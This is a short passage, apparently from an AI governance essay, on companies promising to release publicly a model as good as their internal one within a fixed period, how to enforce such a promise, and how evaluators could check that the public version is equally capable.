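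A company could also promise to release an equally good model within, say, three months of giving a new one to staff. Customers and smaller businesses would benefit most, because they rarely get special access. But a fixed deadline would help less if AI progress sped up, because a three-month lead would mean a larger gap in ability.

Competition already encourages companies to release models quickly, so a promise to do so would matter most when a company had little commercial reason to keep it, for example because it was far ahead. A company could write the promise into customer contracts or its charter, but it could probably change either later, while a law would be harder to avoid.

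Any such promise would also need a test of whether the public version is as good as the internal one. A company could release a weaker model under the same name, or give customers too little computing power to use it properly. Evaluators would have to run both versions on the same tasks, each with the computing power that its users, staff or customers, normally get.
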